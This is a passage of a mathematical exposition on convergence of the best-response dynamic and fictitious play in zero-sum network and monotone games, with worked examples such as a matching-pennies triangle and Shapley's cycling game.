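where x_-ij stands for the current strategies of everyone except i and j. Each pair of players turns up twice in the total, once through i's payoff and once through j's, and so

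Q = Σ_{i<j} (u_i + u_j)(z_i, z_j, x_-ij).

The bracket (u_i + u_j) means that we work out both players' payoffs at the same three arguments and add them.

A difference such as z_i = b_i − x_i is not a strategy: its entries add up to zero and some of them are negative. But an expected payoff is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, and the arithmetic works for any numbers in place of the probabilities. By linearity u_i(z_i, ...) is simply u_i(b_i, ...) − u_i(x_i, ...), the change in payoff when player i switches. With a difference in two places we get a difference of differences:

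u_i(z_i, z_j, x_-ij) = [u_i(b_i, b_j, x_-ij) − u_i(x_i, b_j, x_-ij)] − [u_i(b_i, x_j, x_-ij) − u_i(x_i, x_j, x_-ij)].

The first bracket is player i's gain from switching if player j has already switched, and the second is i's gain if j has not. So the whole expression measures how much j's switch adds to i's gain from switching, and it is zero if j has no influence on i's payoffs. Q adds up these effects in both directions for every pair of players.

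Only pairs appear, even in a game where each payoff depends on all N players, because the joint effect of several players changing their strategies at once is too small to affect the derivative. Suppose an action of player 3 pays 1 if players 1 and 2 both show heads and 0 otherwise. If both raise their probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/2 + h, the action's expected payoff goes from 1/4 to 1/4 + h + h². Each player's change contributes h/2 separately, and their joint effect, h², adds nothing to the derivative at h = 0. The remaining players do influence Q, since their strategies x_-ij set the payoffs that i and j face, but the formula holds those strategies fixed.

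### The triangle at (1, 0, −1)

In the triangle of matching-pennies players, m_i is player i's probability of heads minus that of tails, and φ = |m_2 − m_3| + |m_3 − m_1| + |m_1 − m_2|. At (1, 0, −1), the best responses of players 1, 2 and 3 are heads, tails and heads, which is the point (1, −1, 1). The velocity is therefore (1, −1, 1) − (1, 0, −1) = (0, −1, 2). Player 1 does not move, player 2 moves towards tails, and player 3 moves towards heads twice as fast.

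The difference m_2 − m_3 is 1 and changes at rate −1 − 2 = −3, so its absolute value falls at rate 3. The difference m_3 − m_1 is −2 and rises at rate 2, so its absolute value falls at rate 2. The difference m_1 − m_2 is 1 and grows at rate 1. So φ changes at rate −3 − 2 + 1 = −4. Since φ is 4 here, this rate equals −φ, and Q must be zero.

The individual gains behave less tidily.

| Player | Gain now | Rate from own step | Rate from others' steps | Total rate |
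|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Player 3 moves towards a better strategy, but for an instant it has as much left to gain as before. We can see why from the pairwise formula. Player 1 is already best-responding, so z_1 is zero and only the pair of players 2 and 3 contributes. Player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails while player 3 shows tails, but gains nothing once player 3 has switched to heads, a difference of −2. Player 3 gains 2 by switching to heads while player 2 tosses a fair coin, and 4 once player 2 always shows tails, a difference of +2. These two effects cancel in the sum, as they do at every profile of this game, because whatever one player wins from a neighbour, the neighbour loses.

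Until player 1's two actions tie, at s = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, the gains of players 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 2e^(−2s) and 4e^(−s) − 2e^(−2s), which add up to 4e^(−s). At s = 0.2, player 2's gain has dropped from 2 to 1.34, and player 3's only from 2 to 1.93.

One player's gain can grow even while the total falls. If play starts from (1/2, 0, −1) instead, φ is 3, and the three gains are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, changing at rates −2, −3 and +2. Player 3's gain grows because players 1 and 2 are moving apart, which makes heads more attractive to player 3 faster than player 3 can adjust. The sum still changes at rate −3, which is −φ. Such a proof should therefore follow the total, since neither a single player's gain nor, in general, the largest gain has the same simple derivative.

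### What a positive Q does

The size of Q depends on how the players' payoffs are related. In the earlier matching pennies example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, φ is 0.60 and, in the triangle's notation, m_1 = 0.2 and m_2 = 0.4. The first player moves towards heads, so m_1 rises at rate 0.8, and the second moves towards tails, so m_2 falls at rate 1.4. Therefore φ = |m_1| + |m_2| changes at rate 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.60.

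If only player 2's payoffs change, so that both players win a unit when the coins match and lose one when they differ, φ is 0.44 at the same two strategies. Both best responses are now heads, and the velocities are 0.8 and 0.6. Each player's move towards heads increases the other's gain from switching to heads, and Q = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Exploitability therefore rises at rate −0.44 + 0.96 = 0.52, even though the players are moving towards an equilibrium in which both show heads. It peaks at about 0.51, near s = 0.32, and then falls towards zero.

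Q can stay large near an equilibrium. If both players of this second game are at m = 0.01, close to the equilibrium where both toss fair coins, exploitability is 0.02. But their best responses are still at 1, so Q is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.96, and exploitability grows at a rate almost a hundred times its own size. To bound φ near a mixed equilibrium, we therefore need to know the sign of Q, and knowing that φ is small doesn't help. Several classes of games guarantee the sign, and the triangle belongs to one of them.

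### The same derivative for fictitious play

Fictitious play follows the same path on the clock t, with s = ln t. Since ds/dt = 1/t, the chain rule gives

dφ/dt = (−φ + Q)/t.

Here x is the record of past play, so φ measures what the players could gain against each other's records. Multiplying by t gives a form that is sometimes handier:

d(tφ)/dt = φ + t·(dφ/dt) = Q.

The continuous version of matching pennies can be used as a check. At each switch, only one player's average differs from one half. The difference is 1/(2t), and φ is twice that, or 1/t. So tφ stays at 1, as it must when Q = 0.

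Ewerhart and Valkanova base their proof for networks of two-player games on the product tφ. When the payoffs of the whole network add up to zero, tφ is the sum over players of the highest total that any fixed action would have earned against the neighbours' past play. Against an earlier record of play, today's best responses would have earned at most what the best responses of that date earned. Subtracting the earlier total from today's and letting the two dates come together therefore bounds the growth of tφ from above. The envelope theorem uses the same comparison, but a one-sided bound is enough here, so they need not first show that φ has a derivative. They describe this as a modest simplification of the existing proofs.

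### Who proved what

The method grew out of finite two-player zero-sum games, where Q is zero and dφ/ds = −φ. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, credit versions of that result to Brown's 1951 paper, a 1995 preprint by Hofbauer, and Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*. Brown argued heuristically that continuous fictitious play converges to the equilibria of a zero-sum game. Hofbauer's preprint treated the best-response dynamic rigorously as an equation whose right-hand side may have several values. It also went beyond zero-sum games and, by Hofbauer's later account, showed that just one path leaves each starting point if zᵀAz is negative for every nonzero z whose entries add up to zero. The preprint's stability results hold for fictitious play in separate rounds too. Harris's proof added the exact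 rate at which exploitability falls under fictitious play, which is 1/t.

Hofbauer and Sorin then dropped the assumption that payoffs are linear. In their games, player 1 chooses a point x and player 2 a point y from compact convex sets, and player 1 receives U(x, y) from player 2, where U is concave in x and convex in y. Let α and β be the current best responses, so that φ = U(α, y) − U(x, β). As y moves towards β, the first term changes at a rate of at most U(α, β) − U(α, y), because U is convex in y. As x moves towards α, the second term, −U(x, β), changes at a rate of at most U(x, β) − U(α, β), because U is concave in x. These bounds add up to U(x, β) − U(α, y), which is −φ. So dφ/ds ≤ −φ, with equality if U is linear in each argument, as it is for mixed strategies in finite games. They do not assume that the game has a value. The inequality implies that it does, so the argument is also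 a new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

Hofbauer and Sandholm extended the calculation to any number of populations and to payoffs that can be nonlinear in x. Q appears as a separate term in their calculation, whereas Hofbauer and Sorin's proof accounted for it through the curvature of U in its inequalities. Ewerhart and Valkanova returned to individual players, applying the argument to N players on a network.

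## Games in which the interaction term cannot be positive

With two players, Q is the single term (u_1 + u_2)(z_1, z_2), where z_i is player i's velocity. In a zero-sum game the two payoffs cancel, so Q is zero at every profile.

Q can be zero even when the two payoffs don't sum to zero. Suppose a referee charges player 1 a fee of 0.3 for every tails in matching pennies. The total payoff is then 0 or −0.3, but Q is still zero. The fee depends only on player 1's action, so in Q it multiplies the sum of the entries of z_2, which is zero. More generally, Q is zero whenever u_1 + u_2 is a number that depends only on player 1's action plus a number that depends only on player 2's. *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (2025) studies this class. In any other two-player game, some pair of directions z_1 and z_2 makes Q positive.

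### Zero-sum networks

In a network game, the players sit at the nodes of a graph, and each edge is a two-player game. Each player chooses one action, plays it on all of its edges, and receives the sum of its payoffs from them. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) defines such a game as zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every profile. The triangle of matching-pennies players is an example, and each of its edges is also zero-sum on its own.

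That is not necessary. In an example from the same paper, several evaders each choose an exit, and several inspectors each choose one exit to watch within their own jurisdiction. An evader who picks an unwatched exit wins one unit; otherwise the inspector responsible for that exit wins it. The total payoff always equals the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. But the joint payoff on the edge between one evader and one inspector is 1 if the evader chooses an exit in that inspector's jurisdiction and 0 otherwise.

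Q is zero even so, and the proof is short. Let T(x) be the total payoff of all players. Each payoff in a network game is a sum of terms with one probability from the player and one from a neighbour, so T is quadratic in x. Now move every player a fraction h of the way towards its best response. For h between 0 and 1 the result x + hz is a legitimate strategy profile, so

0 = T(x + hz) = T(x) + h·(...) + h²·Σ_{i<j} (u_i + u_j)(z_i, z_j).

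A polynomial that is zero for every h in an interval has only zero coefficients. The coefficient of h² is Q.

Cai and colleagues prove something slightly stronger, namely that each edge contributes zero by itself. If S(r, s) is the joint payoff on an edge when its two players choose r and s, then in a zero-sum network

S(r, s) + S(1, 1) = S(r, 1) + S(1, s),

where 1 stands for each player's first action. The joint payoff is therefore a part that depends on r plus a part that depends on s, as in the game with the referee. In the evaders' game it depends on the evader alone. The authors use the identity to rewrite any zero-sum network, without changing anyone's payoff at any profile, as a network in which every edge has a constant total.

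Since dφ/ds = −φ at every profile of a zero-sum network, continuous fictitious play should find the equilibria. Ewerhart and Valkanova prove that every limit point of the players' average strategies is a Nash equilibrium, for any graph and any number of players. The same proof works when players can use different actions against different neighbours, subject to constraints such as a fixed number of planes or inspectors, because each permitted combination can be treated as a single action.

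*Fictitious play in `one-against-all' multi-player games* (Sela, 1999) had already covered star-shaped networks, where one central player plays each of the others and must use the same strategy against all of them. The proof merges the outer players into a single opponent who maximises the sum of their payoffs. The outer players do not affect one another's payoffs, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising each payoff separately, and results for two-player games apply. This method does not work for the triangle, which has no central player. Sela's theorem also requires every edge to be zero-sum and, according to Ewerhart and Valkanova, depends on a particular tie-breaking rule.

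In a related model, each player responds to a weighted average of its neighbours' strategies. Hussain and Belardinelli, in *Equilibria and Convergence of Fictitious Play on Network Aggregative Games*, show that these are network games in which a player's payoff matrix is the same on every edge, scaled by the edge's weight. The convergence result therefore covers them when they are zero-sum and no player's own strategy is included in the average it responds to.

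In zero-sum networks, as in two-player zero-sum games, φ(x) is the sum of the players' best available payoffs. Cai and colleagues minimise it with a linear programme, and the minimum, zero, gives an equilibrium. Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. Cai and colleagues give a three-player chain in which the payoffs are (−1, 0, 1) at one equilibrium and (0, 0, 0) at another, so zero exploitability does not determine every player's payoff.

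### Why a zero total is not enough for three players

The proof above used the network structure in one place. In a general game, the coefficient of h² in T(x + hz) contains the joint effect of each pair's moves on everyone's payoff, while Q contains only the effect on the pair itself. If the game is zero-sum, the whole coefficient is zero, and therefore

Q = −Σ_{i<j} Σ_{k≠i,j} u_k(z_i, z_j, x_-ij).

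Q is minus the sum of the joint effects that pairs of players have on the other players' payoffs. In a network game, no part of player k's payoff depends jointly on two other players, so every term is zero. In other games, the terms can be positive or negative. For example, in a three-player zero-sum game, u_1 + u_2 = −u_3, so any joint effect of players 1 and 2 that lowers player 3's payoff adds to Q.

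Ewerhart and Valkanova turn this into a counterexample with a game that Shapley published in 1964, in which fictitious play cycles. Players 1 and 2 choose from three actions each, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Shapley's game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and pays the other two whatever they win. Since the third player has no choices to make, the other two learn exactly as they would in the original game, and their average strategies never converge.

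We can compute Q near the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 choose each action with probability 1/3. If player 2 leans slightly towards left and player 1 slightly towards top, the best responses are top for player 1 and right for player 2. Player 3's payoff is −1 at top–right and averages −2/3 if one or both of the others still mix. The joint effect on player 3's payoff is −1 + 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so Q = 1/3. Exploitability is close to zero here, and it grows.

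Player 3's payoff in this game is a sum of products of two probabilities, so it is bilinear, like payoffs in a network game. But each product multiplies a probability of player 1 by one of player 2, whereas every term in player 3's payoff in a network game must contain a probability of player 3. The failure can also occur when every player has a choice. Ewerhart and Valkanova report a cycling zero-sum game in which each of three players has two actions, though they leave out the details.

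The same trick turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so requiring a three-player game to be zero-sum restricts it very little. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) applies the trick to three firms that choose how much to produce. The interaction between firms 1 and 2 costs each of them βs_1s_2, where s_i is firm i's output. Paying firm 3 the amount 2βs_1s_2 makes these terms sum to zero without changing any firm's incentives. Equilibria also remain hard to compute. According to *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games*, finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is already PPAD-complete, which means as hard as finding one in any finite two-player game. The paper therefore regards zero-sum networks as essentially the broadest class of many-player constant-sum games for which one can hope for efficient algorithms.

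### Monotone games

Zero-sum networks guarantee the sign of Q through payoffs that cancel. Monotone games guarantee it directly. A game is monotone if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all profiles x and y.

Let y = x + hz with z = b − x. Dividing by h² and letting h shrink to zero turns the left side into zᵀDF(x)z, so Q ≤ 0 and dφ/ds ≤ −φ. Conversely, if zᵀDF(x)z ≤ 0 at every x and in every direction z that keeps probabilities adding up to one, integrating along the line from x to y recovers the definition.

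Hofbauer and Sandholm call these games stable. They call the condition on DF "self-defeating externalities" because, when people switch actions, the payoffs of the actions they adopt cannot improve by more than the payoffs of the actions they leave. In traffic, the standard example, each driver who moves to a faster road slows that road down and speeds up the one they left.

Whether rock-paper-scissors is monotone depends on its payoffs. Suppose a large population plays it in random pairs, with payoff w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a draw. Then zᵀDF(x)z = −(w − l)/2 times the squared length of z. If w = 2 and l = 1 and everyone plays rock, the best response is paper. As people switch to paper, its payoff falls at rate 2 and rock's falls at rate 1, so Q = −1. At that point φ is 2 and falls at rate 3. If w = 1 and l = 2, the two payoff rates swap, so Q = +1 and the game is not monotone.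 If w = l, Q is exactly zero.

Hofbauer and Sandholm give several other examples, including wars of attrition, in which two contestants choose how long to wait for a prize and both lose payoff until one leaves, and congestion games in which travel times rise with traffic. These congestion games have a concave potential, and Hadikhanloo and colleagues note that a potential game is monotone exactly when its potential is concave. Monotone games with a continuum of players also appear in the study of mean-field games.

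In a monotone game with N individual players and finitely many actions, Q cannot be negative. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove this by induction, but the pairwise formula gives a shorter proof. If only players i and j move in a direction z, then zᵀDF(x)z is (u_i + u_j)(z_i, z_j, x_-ij). Replacing z_i by −z_i reverses the sign of this expression, but monotonicity requires it to be at most zero in both cases. It must therefore be zero for every pair, so Q is zero.

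This condition also rules out three-way interactions. The expression (u_i + u_j)(z_i, z_j, x_-ij) is zero whatever strategy a third player k uses, so it is still zero if we replace k's strategy with a difference z_k. The resulting three-way terms satisfy u_i = −u_j, and the same argument for the other pairs gives u_j = −u_k and u_k = −u_i. Together these imply u_i = −u_i, so all three terms are zero, and no player's incentives depend on two others jointly. Each player's payoff is therefore a sum over pairs plus an amount that the player's own action does not affect, and we can choose these amounts so that each pair's game is zero-sum.

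So a finite N-player game is monotone exactly when it is a zero-sum network, up to the part of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. Ewerhart and Valkanova credit Hofbauer with pointing out one direction of this equivalence, that every zero-sum network is a stable game.

### Payoffs that curve

The monotonicity condition goes back to Rosen's 1965 work on concave N-person games, in which each player chooses a point from a convex set and has a payoff that is concave in that choice. Here F(x) is the vector of slopes of the players' payoffs with respect to their own choices. If the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, the game is diagonally strictly concave, and Rosen proved that it has only one equilibrium. The strict version needs payoffs that curve, and Hofbauer and Sandholm observe that it never applies to mixed strategies in a finite game, where the inequality always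 holds with equality.

With curved payoffs F(x)·(b − x) no longer equals the gain from deviating, so Rosen's condition does not by itself give dφ/ds ≤ −φ. A different condition does. Suppose the payoffs add up to zero and each u_i is convex in all the other players' choices taken together. As the others move towards their best responses, the best payoff available to player i rises, by convexity, at a rate of at most u_i(b) − u_i(b_i, x_-i). Summing over players gives

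dφ/ds ≤ Σ u_i(b) − φ = −φ,

since payoffs also add up to zero at b. This extends Hofbauer and Sorin's two-player argument. It also locates the trouble with Shapley's game from another side. Player 3's payoff there contains products of one player's probability with another's, and a product xy is not convex in x and y together, though it is linear in each.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet use this convexity instead to show that the equilibria form a convex set, or a single point if the convexity is strict. One of their examples is a contest in which players spend effort s_i to win a prize v, win with probability s_i/Σs_j, and pay c_i per unit of effort. Because the probabilities add up to one, the game becomes zero-sum if each player's cost goes to the others as income, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. A player's chance of winning is convex in the others' efforts, so the bound holds as long as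 total effort stays positive.

The firms that choose how much to produce show Rosen's condition at work. Let the price fall by β for each unit of total output, with a constant cost per unit. If firm i produces z_i less than its best reply, its gain from deviating is βz_i². Working through the best-response dynamic gives

dφ/ds = −φ − β(z_1 + ... + z_N)²,

as long as the best replies are positive. The extra term is negative unless the firms' planned changes cancel out. When all firms want to expand, each firm's expansion lowers the price and makes the others' plans less attractive.

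### Payoff changes that leave best responses alone

The best-response dynamic depends on payoffs only through the best responses, so two games with the same best responses have the same learning paths, even if only one of them is zero-sum.

The simplest change is to add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do, which leaves both Q and φ unchanged. Ewerhart and Valkanova use this for two-player games they call conflicts, in which the players' chances of winning add up to one. Player i's payoff is the chance of winning times a valuation v_ij, minus a cost that depends on i's own action. Examples include all-pay auctions and Colonel Blotto games, in which generals divide troops between battlefields.

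When both players value winning equally, subtracting half the valuation from each player's payoff and adding the opponent's cost makes the two payoffs sum to zero. Neither adjustment depends on the player's own action, so best responses do not change. A network of such conflicts therefore becomes a zero-sum network, and fictitious play converges on any graph.

Unequal valuations multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive factor, which changes φ but not the best responses. Take matching pennies with player 2's payoffs doubled, at heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The gains δ_1 and δ_2 are 0.32 and 0.56, so φ is 0.88. Q is 1.12, so φ rises at rate 0.24, although the players move as they did before the doubling. The weighted sum δ_1 + δ_2/2 is 0.60 and falls at rate 0.60. Convergence still follows, because φ is at most the weighted sum divided by the smallest weight. *Exploration-Exploitation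 in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) shows that rescaling each player's payoffs turns weighted zero-sum networks of this kind into networks in which the payoffs on every edge have a constant sum.

Suitable weights always exist for conflicts in a network without cycles. We can start from any player, rescale each neighbour so that the two valuations on their shared edge agree, and then do the same for the neighbours' neighbours. Each new player shares an edge with only one player already reached, so there is only one valuation to match. Fictitious play therefore converges in every acyclic conflict network.

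When the network is a cycle, the last player's payoffs must be rescaled to match on two edges, which can be impossible. In one of Ewerhart and Valkanova's examples, three players form a triangle, and each values winning at 6 against the next player and 3 against the previous one. If player 1's payoffs stay fixed, player 2's must be doubled to match on their shared edge, and player 3's must then be multiplied by four to match player 2's. But matching on the edge between players 3 and 1 would require multiplying player 1's payoffs by eight, so no rescaling matches all three edges. Fictitious play can cycle in this game.

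### How large the classes are

For finite games, these conditions are equalities, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs satisfies them with probability zero. With ten players and two actions each, a player's incentives depend on the difference between its two payoffs for each of the 512 combinations of the others' actions, which makes 5,120 numbers across all players. In a monotone game, 55 free parameters determine all of these numbers, one for each player's own preference between its actions and one for each of the 45 pairs of players. Allowing each player its own weight adds at most nine more.

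A small change in payoffs can also take a game out of this class. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that a strictly stable population game stays strictly stable after any sufficiently small change in payoffs, because it satisfies strict inequalities. Games with N individual players and finitely many actions never satisfy them strictly. But if we alter each payoff in a two-player zero-sum game by at most ε, then Q can't exceed 8ε, so exploitability still falls wherever it is above 8ε.

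The proof only requires Q to be non-positive in the directions b(x) − x that the players take, and a game could satisfy this without being monotone. But this condition depends on the best responses at each profile, so it is much harder to check than a condition on the payoffs alone.

### Testing a given game

Checking directly whether a network is zero-sum requires adding up the payoffs in all K^N cells of the payoff table. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) restates a much faster test by Cai and colleagues. For each player and each pair of that player's actions, the test computes the largest change in total payoff that switching between the two actions can cause. The network has a constant total exactly when this largest change is zero in every case.

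The maximisation is easy because most of the total cancels. *Semidefinite network games* (2023), which extends the test to players who choose matrices, notes that edges not touching player i drop out of the difference. One term per neighbour remains, so each neighbour's worst action can be found separately. With ten players and ten actions, this takes 81,000 comparisons. If the total is constant, subtracting it from one player's payoff makes it zero.

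To test whether Q is zero without computing the totals, one can check the identity S(r, s) + S(1, 1) = S(r, 1) + S(1, s) on each edge. This test also identifies games that become zero-sum only after adding payoffs that players can't influence. If players' payoffs can be rescaled, each edge fixes the ratio between its two players' weights, and the ratios must multiply to one around every cycle. This condition fails in the cyclic conflict network, where they multiply to eight.

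Among games with curved payoffs, monotonicity is easier to check when the payoffs are quadratic, because DF is then the same matrix at every profile and one eigenvalue calculation is enough. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) relates conditions for monotonicity to the shape of the network. In one of its models, each player chooses an effort x_i at a cost of x_i²/2, and the benefit per unit of effort falls by K times the sum of the neighbours' efforts. For three players who are all linked, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of links is −1, and the game is strictly monotone if K is between 0 and 1. For a star with four outer players, that eigenvalue is −2, and K must be below 1/2.

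*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for polynomial payoffs, deciding whether a game is monotone is strongly NP-hard as soon as one player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own choice. No polynomial-time test therefore exists unless P = NP, but some games can still be certified as monotone. A game is monotone if −zᵀDF(x)z is never negative, which can be proved by writing this polynomial as a sum of squares, with correction terms for the limits on the players' choices. Searching for such a certificate of a fixed size takes polynomial time, and almost every monotone game has one of some finite size. If the search fails, the game may still be monotone, because a larger certificate might exist.

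## From the derivative bound to convergence

In zero-sum networks and monotone games, dφ/ds ≤ −φ. To see what this implies over time, multiply φ by e^s and apply the product rule:

d(e^s φ)/ds = e^s (dφ/ds + φ) ≤ 0.

So e^s φ never rises above its starting value, which is φ(0), and

φ(s) ≤ φ(0)e^(−s).

Fictitious play runs through the same profiles with t = e^s, so tφ cannot rise and φ(t) ≤ φ(1)/t. Exploitability halves at least once every 0.69 units of s under the best-response dynamic, but under fictitious play each halving may take as long as all the play before it. Cutting φ to a thousandth of its starting value takes at most 6.9 units of s, which means t grows by a factor of at most 1,000. The numbers of players and actions affect these bounds only through the starting value of φ.

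### The triangle after t = 1

Suppose the three matching-pennies players are again at (1, 0, −1), and that this is their record of play at t = 1. They respond with heads, tails and heads. Each total t·m_i goes up by one per unit of time while player i shows heads and down by one while player i shows tails. The totals start at 1, 0 and −1, and until the first player changes they are t, 1 − t and t − 2. At t = 1.5 the totals of players 2 and 3 are equal, so player 1 is indifferent for an instant and then changes to tails. From then on, one player changes every unit of time.

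| t | Profile (m_1, m_2, m_3) | φ | 4/t | Coins shown next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 4 | 4 | heads, tails, heads |
| 1.5 | (1, −1/3, −1/3) | 8/3 | 8/3 | tails, tails, heads |
| 2.5 | (0.2, −0.6, 0.2) | 1.6 | 1.6 | tails, heads, heads |
| 3.5 | (−1/7, −1/7, 3/7) | 8/7 | 8/7 | tails, heads, tails |
| 4.5 | (−1/3, 1/9, 1/9) | 8/9 | 8/9 | heads, heads, tails |
| 5.5 | (−1/11, 3/11, −1/11) | 8/11 | 8/11 | heads, tails, tails |
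| 6.5 | (1/13, 1/13, −3/13) | 8/13 | 8/13 | heads, tails, heads |
| 7.5 | (1/5, −1/15, −1/15) | 8/15 | 8/15 | tails, tails, heads |

At t = 7.5 the totals are 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, as at t = 1.5, and the cycle of six steps starts again. The profile is a repeating pattern divided by t, so it shrinks towards (0, 0, 0), where every player tosses a fair coin.

We can also see why φ = 4/t. In this game φ is twice the gap between the largest and smallest m_i, so tφ is twice the gap between the highest and lowest totals. The players with those totals always show the same coin, so the gap stays at 2, and tφ at 4, while the middle player moves the other way and catches up with one of them.

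### Best responses that jump

The product rule above applies only where φ has a derivative, and player 1's part of φ has none at t = 1.5, where player 1's best responses tie. Between t = 1 and t = 2.5, the best payoff available to player 1, multiplied by t, is |3 − 2t|, which falls at rate 2 before the tie and rises at rate 2 after it. This corner happens to cancel when the players' parts are summed. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) note in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that in a typical two-player game, every strategy of the opponent outside finitely many hyperplanes has a single best response. A learning path may cross these hyperplanes repeatedly.

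At a tie the rule "move towards a best response" allows more than one direction, so the dynamic is a differential inclusion, written

dx/ds ∈ b(x) − x,

where b(x) now stands for the whole set of best responses. A differential equation prescribes one velocity at each point. A differential inclusion gives a set of permitted velocities, and the path may use any of them. In Oyama (2014), in *Lecture Notes on Set-Valued Dynamical Systems*, a solution is a path whose speed has a fixed upper limit and which satisfies the rule at almost every time, meaning at all times except a set of total length zero. A player may therefore have no well-defined velocity at the instant of a switch.

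A solution exists from every starting profile if the set b(x) is never empty, is convex, and has a closed graph. Convexity means that any mixture of two best responses is itself a best response. A closed graph means that if x_k tends to x, and best responses to x_k tend to some strategy, that strategy is a best response to x. Best responses in finite games meet all three conditions.

Without convexity, a path may not exist. Suppose two players of matching pennies start with records of half heads. Their exploitability is zero and cannot rise, so the records must stay at one half, which requires both players to toss fair coins at almost every moment. If the rule let them choose only heads or tails at each instant, no path would satisfy it. Ewerhart and Valkanova raise this difficulty about *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games*, which gives a shorter convergence proof by a different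 route but assumes pure choices.

Showing that dφ/ds ≤ −φ at almost every time is not enough to prove that φ decays, because φ could still rise during the remaining times. The Cantor function, for example, climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero at almost every point. In a finite game, the strategies move at bounded speed and the payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, so φ also changes at a bounded rate. It is therefore the integral of its derivative, which rules out such a rise and gives the bound e^(−s).

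Hofbauer and Sorin need a longer argument for this, because the curved payoffs in their games can be infinitely steep at the edge of the set of choices, as −√y is at y = 0. They show that if a coordinate is positive at one time, then h units of s later it is still at least e^(−h) times as large, because the best response cannot reduce it any faster. A positive coordinate therefore never returns to zero, so the path moves from one face of the set to another only finitely often, and between those moves φ changes at a locally bounded rate.

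### A proof that does not differentiate φ

Ewerhart and Valkanova avoid most of this by working with the product tφ and comparing its values at two times. Let a_i(t) be player i's play at time t and X_i(t) its integral from 0 to t, so that x_i = X_i/t. Let A_ij be player i's payoff matrix in the two-player game with neighbour j. Play before t = 1 can be anything. After that, a_i(t) is always a best response to the neighbours' averages.

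In a zero-sum network φ is the sum of the best available payoffs, and the current actions earn exactly those payoffs against the record. Multiplying by t turns averages into totals:

tφ(t) = Σ a_i(t)·A_ij X_j(t),

where the sum runs over every player i and each of i's neighbours j.

Now go back to an earlier date r. The best responses of that date did at least as well against the record of that date as the actions of date t would have done, so

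rφ(r) ≥ Σ a_i(t)·A_ij X_j(r).

Subtracting the inequality from the equation leaves only the play between the two dates:

tφ(t) − rφ(r) ≤ Σ a_i(t)·A_ij [X_j(t) − X_j(r)].

In the triangle, take t = 2 and r = 1. At t = 2 the players show tails, tails and heads, and the totals are 1, −1 and 0. Their actions earn 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 against this record, so tφ = 4. Against the record at r = 1, the same actions would have earned −1 + 2 + 1 = 2, while the best responses at that time earned 4. The inequality is therefore 4 − 4 ≤ 4 − 2. The slack of 2 comes from player 1, who showed heads until t = 1.5. For any r between 1.5 and 2, both sides are zero.

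Finally, we divide by t − r and let r approach t. The average of a_j between r and t tends to a_j(t) at almost every t, so the right-hand side tends to Σ a_i(t)·A_ij a_j(t). This sum is the players' total payoff from their current actions, which is zero in a zero-sum network.

We can bound the slope of tφ from the left without assuming that tφ is differentiable. The upper-left Dini derivative of a function g at t is the upper limit of the slopes [g(t) − g(r)]/(t − r) as r approaches t from below. Every function has one at every point, although it may be infinite. For example, |3 − 2t| has no derivative at t = 1.5, because its slope is −2 from the left and +2 from the right, but its upper-left Dini derivative there is −2. Ewerhart and Valkanova show that the upper-left Dini derivative of tφ is at most zero at almost every t.

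They conclude that tφ cannot rise because it is continuous, but continuity is not enough when the bound holds only at almost every time. The Cantor function, for example, is continuous and rises even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The inequality between two dates fills this gap. It limits the rise of tφ over any interval to a fixed multiple of the interval's length, and a function with that property cannot rise over a set of times of total length zero. So tφ(t) ≤ φ(1), and no player can gain more than φ(1)/t by deviating.

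### When the rate is exactly 1/t

The comparison also works with a later date r. The inequality is the same, but t − r is now negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. The lower limit of the slopes from the right is then at least zero, so tφ cannot fall either. Therefore tφ is constant in every zero-sum network, and φ(t) = φ(1)/t. Ewerhart and Valkanova stress that this rate does not depend on the size of the network.

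Two paths from the same starting profile may separate depending on how the players break ties, but they have the same exploitability at every time t. It also follows that players who start away from equilibrium never reach it in finite time.

Ostrovski and van Strien's calculation for a single player explains where the constant comes from. In a two-player game, t times a player's best payoff against the record changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff. The same holds for each player in a network, because payoffs are sums over neighbours. In the triangle, player 1 earns −2 per unit of time from t = 1 to t = 1.5, and t times the best payoff drops from 1 to 0. Player 1 then earns 2 per unit of time, and the product rises to 2. The individual products rise and fall, but their rates of change add up to the total payoff, which is zero, so their sum stays constant.

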